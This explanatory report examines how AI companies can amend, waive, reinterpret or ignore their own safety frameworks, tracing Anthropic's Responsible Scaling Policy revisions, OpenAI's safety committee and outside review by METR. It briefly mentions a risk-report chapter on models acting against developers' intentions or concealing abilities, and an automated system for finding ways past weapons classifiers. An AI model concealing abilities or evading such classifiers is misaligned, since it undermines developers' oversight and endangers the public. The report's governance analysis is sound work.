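# Governance frameworks that AI operators cannot override: how they are built and where they fail

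## What it means for a framework to bind the people who run the system

Companies that develop advanced AI publish safety rules for themselves, and governments have begun to add their own. These rules typically require a company to test a new system for dangerous abilities and to hold it back if the tests go badly. But the rules may not bind anyone, because the people who run the company can often change, suspend or ignore them.

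In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, an opinion article about the AI company's plan to sell shares to the public, Sharma (2026) imagines a chief executive deciding whether to approve a routine launch. Customers have a delivery date, and the company has reserved the computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a revenue shortfall for the quarter. Responsible AI was easy to support as a slogan, but a delay now means that somebody must accept revenue below target. Sharma asks who has the power to insist on a delay and whether that decision would stand if the chief executive objected.

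An operator is the firm that builds and runs an AI system, together with the executives who make its decisions. A business that buys access to the system and uses it is a customer. A framework is a standing set of rules on what the operator must or must not do before it trains, uses or releases a system, and an override is any way around one of those rules. Much of a typical framework consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, calls if-then commitments. These require a specific response if a model reaches a capability threshold that the company set in advance. For example, if a model can give real help with making a biological weapon, the required response might be a delay until security improves. At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and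 many of the measures in them are voluntary.

### Five routes of override

Suppose an operator's framework requires four weeks of outside testing before any new model is released. If the testing would delay a launch, the operator's executives have five ways to stay on schedule: they can amend the rule, waive it, reinterpret it, ignore it, or replace the people who enforce it.

To amend the rule, they strike the four weeks from the policy, publish the new version and launch. Anthropic did this when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause from version 3 of its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says Anthropic gave extensive public reasoning for the change. In *Ulises revisitado*, the political theorist Jon Elster notes that India's parliament likewise regularly amended the constitution when the supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional. The amendments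 were legal, but Elster thinks the habit violated constitutionalism, which depends on constitutions changing more slowly than ordinary policy.

A waiver suspends a rule in one case without changing its text. If the chief executive excuses one launch from testing, the rule still applies to the next model unless that model also gets an exemption. Romania's constituent assembly created a power of this kind in 1991 by providing a way to rescind decisions of the constitutional court.

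The executives can also avoid a policy without an exemption, by reinterpreting it. They decide that the model is an update of one that testers have already examined, so a policy on new models does not apply. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) discussed this move as casuistry in *An Essay on Bargaining*. A negotiator who wants to retreat from a commitment looks for "a rationalized reinterpretation" of it that even the other side will accept. Loose wording makes one easy to find. Schelling's example is a pledge of "proportionate contributions", which has several meanings. Unless the audience knows which one applies, it cannot tell whether anyone has kept the pledge.

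North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) describes a well-documented case of rulers plainly disregarding a rule, the Stuart kings' treatment of their creditors in seventeenth-century England. In 1617 James I raised £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year ended he paid the interest, refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders then went years without interest and did not get their principal back until 1628. An AI company that ignored its testing rule would launch its system anyway and say nothing. AI companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that they kept their promises best on measures such as watermarking (marking content as machine-made) and worst on securing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

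Replacing the people who enforce a framework takes longer and can achieve more. If a head of safety refuses to approve a launch, the operator can replace them with someone who will. The Stuarts could dismiss judges who displeased them, and in the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many of the boroughs that elected members of Parliament. Those boroughs then returned 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the opposition Whigs. The Crown did not have to change the rules on Parliament's powers, because few members would now use those powers against it.

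An operator that cannot avoid a rule in one way can try another. For example, a clause that only a unanimous board can amend gives little protection if the chief executive decides what it means.

### Who cannot override the rule

Every rule can be overridden by someone. Germany's constitution exempts basic rights from amendment, yet Elster points out that even such clauses do not bind in the strict sense, because people can always act outside the constitution. A board can change company policy, a legislature can repeal a statute it passed, and whoever can rebuild a system can leave out a technical lock. A rule is therefore non-overridable only for a particular group of people, when that group cannot override it alone. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament put William and Mary on the throne in place of James II, the king could no longer change the terms of royal loans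 without Parliament's assent. The terms could still change, and the government could still act in a crisis, but the king could not do either alone.

It helps to ask of any safety rule who could override it, how quickly and with what consequences, who would notice, and who could enforce it. If the chief executive alone can rewrite the four-week testing rule, one person can remove it in an afternoon with only some embarrassment. If a change instead needs the consent of an outside board and takes effect ninety days after public notice, the same executives have to persuade people whose pay does not depend on the launch. By the time the change takes effect, the quarter in which they were tempted to drop the rule will be over.

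Even when a framework is published, it is hard to know whether anyone would notice if the developer weakened it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* tracked revisions at two developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, and found changes that made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. In one framework, discretionary language replaced "would" in several places. As the study acknowledges, developers may make such edits because they have learned that a rule was badly calibrated, but without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is correcting a rule or backing away from a commitment. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes of this kind, records a subtler case in which a promise to delete model weights disappeared from a revised policy. The accompanying post announced the end of hard unilateral commitments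 in general but did not mention that promise.

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that whether a framework counts as governance depends entirely on who enforces it. On this view, oversight that runs under the authority of the company it oversees is not governance at all, just as a football team cannot referee its own match and drivers cannot issue their own licences. Stricter commitments cannot fix this. Sawaf's example is OpenAI's plan to allow adult content for users who pass an age check. According to a single press report, safety staff raised the alarm and the company proceeded.

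That one episode proves little, and Sawaf offers it only as an illustration. The argument is persuasive where every guardian answers to the chief executive. It is weaker where a company has divided its powers, because some guardians may hold office on terms the executives do not control. Sawaf partly concedes this by remarking that institutions that call themselves self-governing usually give authority to outsiders. An internal guardian's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss that person, which varies between companies.

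### Precommitment and credible commitment

An operator might accept a rule it cannot escape so that a later temptation cannot change its decision. Theorists call this precommitment, which means removing or penalising one's own future options. In the classic example, from Homer, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of Elster's book on the subject, lists the dangers that people guard against in this way, including passion and changing preferences. It also lists their methods: removing an option, penalising it, delaying it, or keeping themselves from knowing that it exists.

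Ulysses needed a rope and a crew who would refuse to untie him. The second chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes a passage in which the philosopher Spinoza compares this crew to judges whom a king has told to disregard any unlawful command, even his own. When the judges refuse such a command from the king, they are following his earlier order. A safety officer with real authority to stop a launch would be in the same position with a chief executive.

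Elster later came to doubt how far the story of Ulysses applies to groups rather than individuals. In 1979 he had described periodic elections and independent central banks as ways a democracy binds itself. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) thought a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip was closer to the truth: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." He adds that Ulysses also stopped the rowers' ears with wax. In a typical case from Elster's essay, a group with 51 percent of the votes in a constituent assembly favours strong property rights and fears that it will soon be a minority. It uses its majority to write those rights into the constitution and to require 67 percent for their repeal, which binds its opponents but hardly binds the group itself.

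He also doubts that a society can bind itself the way a person can, because only international bodies with powers of enforcement stand outside it. A person who fears squandering an inheritance can rely on a separate institution, such as a bank that sells a certificate no one will cash for a year.

A company is better placed to bind itself than a society is, because courts, regulators, creditors and customers are outside it and can hold it to its commitments. But Seip's remark applies fully to companies. When founders write a safety rule into a charter, it may restrain future shareholders or a future chief executive while the founders keep the power to change it. For each rule, one has to check whether it restrains the person most likely to be tempted to break it.

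Schelling was interested in what a party can gain from others by being bound. In his main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's valuation and would not believe a simple refusal to pay more. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to him. The seller can see this, so he believes the buyer's refusal.

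In Schelling's example, a buyer commits to a maximum price by betting a third party that he won't pay more, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. If the person owed a penalty is open to negotiation, the penalty only moves the negotiation to that person. A commitment is firmer when that person is out of reach or has a reputation to protect, and firmer still when nobody present can undo it, as with the time lock on a bank vault. Others must also be able to see whether the commitment has been kept. Nobody can measure whether a government has kept a promise to stimulate exports "as much as possible", and a company's promise of "appropriate" testing has much the same problem.

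A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because the promiser would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Schelling observed that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued. This right helps them borrow money, because lenders can hold them to their promise to repay.

In their study of the English Crown, North and Weingast argue that a ruler can earn trust either by behaving well for a long time or by submitting to rules that leave no leeway, and that good behaviour alone has very seldom lasted. Reputation restrains a ruler who expects to borrow again, but it fails in a war that threatens the ruler's survival, when the future counts for little and default becomes attractive. (A developer that fears losing to its rivals may reason the same way.) After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation and had to consent to changes in loans, and the king could no longer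 dismiss judges at will. The removal of two kings within living memory also gave some credibility to the threat of removing another. The king could no longer default at will, and he was able to borrow enough to fight a major war against France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while interest on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s.

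Historians have disputed the story. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports critics' objections that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that neither interest rates nor the protection of property improved sharply afterwards. The article credits a different set of constitutional reforms. The case is therefore weak evidence for how much a binding rule lowers interest rates or increases the size of loans. The reasons lenders prefer a borrower who cannot rewrite the terms on its own do not depend on the exact date or size of the effect.

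### When a promise holds

The theory reduces to a comparison. Let *G* be what the operator gains by breaking a promise, *L* the penalty if someone enforces it, and *p* the chance that someone does. Against an operator that weighs only costs and benefits, the promise holds when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying the launch would cost the company $3 billion, so *G* is $3 billion. If the fine is $1 million and there is a 50 percent chance of enforcement, the expected penalty is $500,000, or one six-thousandth of the gain, so the company launches. At the same odds, only a fine above $6 billion would stop it. If the company instead has a 10 percent chance of losing its $100 billion operating licence, the expected penalty is $10 billion and it waits, as it would at any risk above 3 percent.

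The chance of enforcement is the product of several probabilities. Suppose outsiders have a 50 percent chance of noticing the breach, the regulator then has a 40 percent chance of acting, and the sanction has a 50 percent chance of surviving appeal. Together these give the 10 percent above. If the company can hide its test results and cut the chance of detection to 10 percent, *p* falls to 2 percent and the expected penalty to $2 billion, so the company launches even though the law and the licence have not changed. Schelling's problem with the third party also applies here. If everyone expects the regulator to settle for $20 billion because revoking the licence would hurt too many customers, a 10 percent chance of enforcement again gives an expected penalty of only $2 billion.

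A company also has less to gain by breaking its word if it can afford to wait. Sharma proposes that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, covering computing bills, customer obligations and executive pay, and that boards set money aside for it. Parliament did something similar when it granted William III enough tax revenue to remove much of the Crown's motive for default.

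The formula simplifies by treating the operator as a single, calculating decision-maker. A fine on the company may not affect the executive whose bonus depends on the launch, and some executives will keep a promise at a loss because they believe in it. A framework matters most when such executives lose that belief or are replaced by people who don't share it.

The constraints that might bind an AI operator include the company's own policies, internal vetoes, ownership structures such as trusts and special shares, statutes, and technical locks. Aviation and nuclear power offer decades of experience with operators who work under certificates or licences they cannot change on their own.

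## Safety policies that companies write and can rewrite

Most leading AI operators work under a safety policy they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The company has issued nine versions in under three years and publicly explained most of the changes, so readers can trace a single promise, to pause if safety measures fell behind, from its first wording to its removal in February 2026.

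### From threshold to decision

A framework of this kind starts with capability thresholds. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic attaches safeguards to each threshold and, until 2026, grouped them into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The weapons threshold required ASL-3, which includes classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones), limits on who may use the model without classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the safeguards, and controls against theft of the model's weights.

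Employees then test each model and judge whether it has reached a threshold. Under the current procedure, Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or release. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of the board. The company then publishes the report with sensitive details removed.

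Companies have much of their discretion in interpreting test results. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that thresholds set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models by then passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. An operator under more pressure could decide on the same evidence not to apply them, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides what the policy's wording means, so the company can adopt a convenient reading without outside approval.

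Anthropic's version history includes a candid review of the first year, published in October 2024. One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one field, staff had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold safety margin the policy required between the tested model and the danger point. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. Both changes may have been sensible, since hurried tests are often poor, but the company that broke the rules also judged how much the breach mattered and rewrote them.

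### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the promise in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critique of the policy's later rewrite. In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

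The promise always had an exception. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0, which said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

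Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its unconditional commitments are mainly to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, pursue its published safety goals and report on risk. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide recommendations, which include the more expensive measures, such as security strong enough to keep state-backed attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write a case showing how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

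An appendix to version 3.0 describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good. If a single rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

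These clauses do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although it gives this prospect as its reason for rewriting the policy. It also decides for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is clear or strong enough. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could lower if competitors were lax, and now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

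Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to its safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The policy does not give the Trust a veto. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a change until then.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause |
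| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider exception for careless rivals; six months instead of three between full rounds of tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general promise to pause; new public goals, risk reports and outside review |
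| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; full risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

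In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, a small amendment in version 2.2 of its policy removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a few employees stealing the weights would hardly affect. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was still narrowing a standard just as it had to meet it. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving the Trust powers over outside review that executives cannot exercise for it.

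### Reasons and objections

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Two disappointments strengthened Anthropic's case for rewriting its safety policy. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous test results were weak evidence, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It had also left its higher safety levels largely undefined and came to doubt that one company could ever meet them. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most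 capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

Williams and Freund also argue that when a threshold triggers a very expensive response, the company has a reason to deny that it has reached the threshold. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise, pause and fall behind; keep the promise but use the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding; or openly drop the promise and offer something in its place. They consider the third option the best. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and their rather negative first reaction to the new version softened on a closer reading. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with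 unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was better than silently breaking the promise later, but he objects that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls that on more than a dozen occasions Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound them as Ulysses was bound to the mast. When a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions as they stood and had not claimed that they would never change.

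Anthropic benefited from this impression while it lasted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, argues that the company and its staff used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputes parts of this account. But he accepts that the company in its early text, and many employees, himself included, showed poor judgement by presenting the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be.

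Critics also charge that Anthropic dropped the promise once it began to constrain the company, and the timing partly supports them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level-researcher threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later version 3.0 abolished the threshold, along with the written safety case that crossing it would have required. However, Thomas reports that many staff could see discussions of a similar rewrite as early as January 2025, and Anthropic did not lower any safeguard then in place. The most likely explanation is that the company foresaw burdensome obligations and removed them before they took effect.

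Anthropic lost trust when it rewrote its safety policy. Mowshowitz calls public anger the enforcement mechanism of the old policy, and he now treats everything in the new one as a statement of intent. Anthropic's directors evidently judged that the change was worth the loss of trust. Fewer people will act on a second promise of the same kind, so it will be less useful to the company.

### Clauses about competitors at other companies

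Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess severe risks before release. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

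Outsiders can check OpenAI's 2025 clause more easily than Google DeepMind's, because a rival's release is public and OpenAI promised to say when it had used the clause. Google DeepMind named no event or procedure. But under both clauses, the company that would save money by relaxing a safeguard also decides whether a competitor's conduct justifies doing so.

### Goals and reports in place of the promise

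Anthropic introduced two kinds of document to make up for the commitments it withdrew. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals, many with target dates. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", and it promises to avoid weakening a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

One goal Anthropic set itself in February 2026 was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed everything that the participants in its reward programme could find together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with the reward programmes it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic met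 this target although nobody could enforce it, but it had also chosen the goal, designed the test and graded the result. A goal that conflicted with a launch would be a harder test of such targets.

The second kind of document, the Risk Report, appears every three to six months and covers Anthropic's public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a long chapter on the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions. The chapter argues from eight numbered claims, so a reader who disagrees with the conclusion can identify which claim to dispute. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment and a section on the argument's limitations.

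In each report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the report alone, and the board and the Trust must both agree. This is the strongest check in version 3.0 because it involves people outside management when competition is most likely to distort the decision. But management writes the report, so it first judges how much the argument matters.

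Williams and Freund think both documents add real transparency, and they know of no other leading developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they complain that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, which would have been little burden and easy to check.

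Independent researchers have tried to grade the industry as a whole. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight promises they had made to the White House in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was little more than half. The average for the security of model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of these may protect their weights well but publish nothing about it, so the scores reflect openness as much as conduct. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the text of twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent, which suggests that the weaknesses are shared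 across the industry.

### Outside review without a veto

Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covered a highly capable model and the public version left out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also demand a review at any time. Reviewers and their organisations may have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything and, apart from confidential details, may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

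The outside reviewers of Anthropic's report cannot stop anything. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of that point, then asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes the outside review will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust see the report, but it has not promised this.

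METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the August report's chapter on automated research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July had posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and judged that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

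Anthropic had the right to remove unpublished information from the review, but METR was entitled to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers therefore knew when evidence was missing, even though they could not weigh it themselves.

This kind of review makes it harder for a company to stand by a convenient judgement, because people with inside knowledge have publicly disagreed with it. But the review can come late. METR's view of the July models appeared sixteen weeks after the date it concerned, when Anthropic was about to release newer ones. If METR had found the risk unacceptable, it could have told the public but not withdrawn a model from use.

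### What followed when Anthropic met its own threshold

The threshold for automated research concerns AI that speeds up the development of more AI. Anthropic regards this as especially serious because every other danger could then arrive faster. Under version 3.1 of its safety policy, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also reached if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would have seen without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible main cause.

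Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each increase threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. A company progressing at double that rate would achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a single year. This is much harder than doubling its researchers' productivity, since twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

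In July, Anthropic narrowed the definition in version 3.4. It excluded cases where AI tools only keep progress at its usual pace, even if progress would have been half as fast without them, because a steady pace is not strong evidence of a process that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating.

Anthropic soon reached the threshold even under the narrower definition. In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, the company had warned investors that it might "imminently" do so, and on 10 November 2026 it told them that it had. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that the model had not met the threshold but called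 this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers expected progress as well as observed progress.

The policy required little in response. Anthropic's list of measures for this threshold includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, better alignment tests (which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and Risk Reports with outside review. According to a footnote, the list only summarises plans made elsewhere in the policy and related documents. The main new obligation was outside review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. Under the 2023 or 2025 text, a company without adequate safeguards for such a threshold would have had to stop, unless it used the exception for careless rivals.

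Anthropic nonetheless slowed down. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. He says the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

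This is evidence against the harshest reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic would never again make a serious sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if the company ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Whether six weeks is long enough is debatable. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

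It is also doubtful that the policy required the delay. Anthropic must hold back when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and such evidence is hard to find when rivals are only months behind. The delay fits better with the sentence added in version 3.1, under which Anthropic remains free to pause in cases the policy does not cover.

Amodei (2026) announced these steps in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls them voluntary and unilateral and hopes to formalise them over time. He also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still listed the 8 July version as current. Until the company writes the delay into a rule, its executives can end it at will.

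## Who inside a company can stop a release

An internal veto gives someone in the company other than its executives the power to keep a model from customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such arrangements, but they differ in who holds the power and when that person can use it.

### Anthropic's decision chain

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the company's own models for dangers. Before each release, it examines whether the new model could help cyberattackers. According to Sharma, who read the company's share prospectus, Anthropic then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this work.

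Under Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, so the officer can formally block a launch by refusing to approve it. But the policy has no rule on who can appoint or dismiss the officer, or on what happens if the two disagree.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust become involved later, and they must approve a Risk Report only if its argument relies on the danger from rivals. Anthropic publishes these reports every few months, not with each model. Suppose it publishes one in August and releases a much stronger model in September. It must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis. They might not vote on a report covering the model until November or later, after customers had used it for two months. If they then refuse approval, the policy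 has no provision for withdrawing the model.

The directors still have the ordinary powers of a board, so they can instruct or dismiss the chief executive, but they have no set role in deciding whether to release a particular model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. Frazier did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for deferring to the board on such decisions. The directors would have to step in uninvited, which they can do only if they learn in time that there is a release to stop.

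### OpenAI's decision chain

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks under the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Altman can reject the group's advice but not a decision by the Safety and Security Committee, which does not report to him and can intervene after he decides.

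The SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls OpenAI's commercial company but owns only 26 percent of it. The commercial company has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, considered it unusual for a minority owner to have this kind of oversight. He said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that he expected the SSC to play a "pretty active role".

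OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to reduce a model's risks before release, and it can halt the release altogether, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Those thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. If tests reveal another danger, Altman cannot justify the release to the SSC by saying that the model met the thresholds.

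The SSC had four members when OpenAI's board defined its powers in September 2024: its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. All members are part-time directors of the foundation. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who regard the 2025 restructuring as a loss for the public, reported that every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the commercial board. If the SSC had voted that summer on whether to halt a launch, every voter except the chair would also have been a director of the company that wanted to launch.

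That month the foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board but not to the commercial board, whose meetings he attends as a non-voting observer.

To limit the conflict, OpenAI's rules bar both the SSC's members and the commercial directors from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

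### What the attorneys general can enforce

Two state attorneys general made the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a condition of not opposing the company's 2025 restructuring. OpenAI therefore has less freedom to abolish the committee than if it had created it only in its own bylaws. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. In Delaware, where OpenAI's foundation is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". OpenAI originally proposed ending the non-profit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan after both officials intervened.

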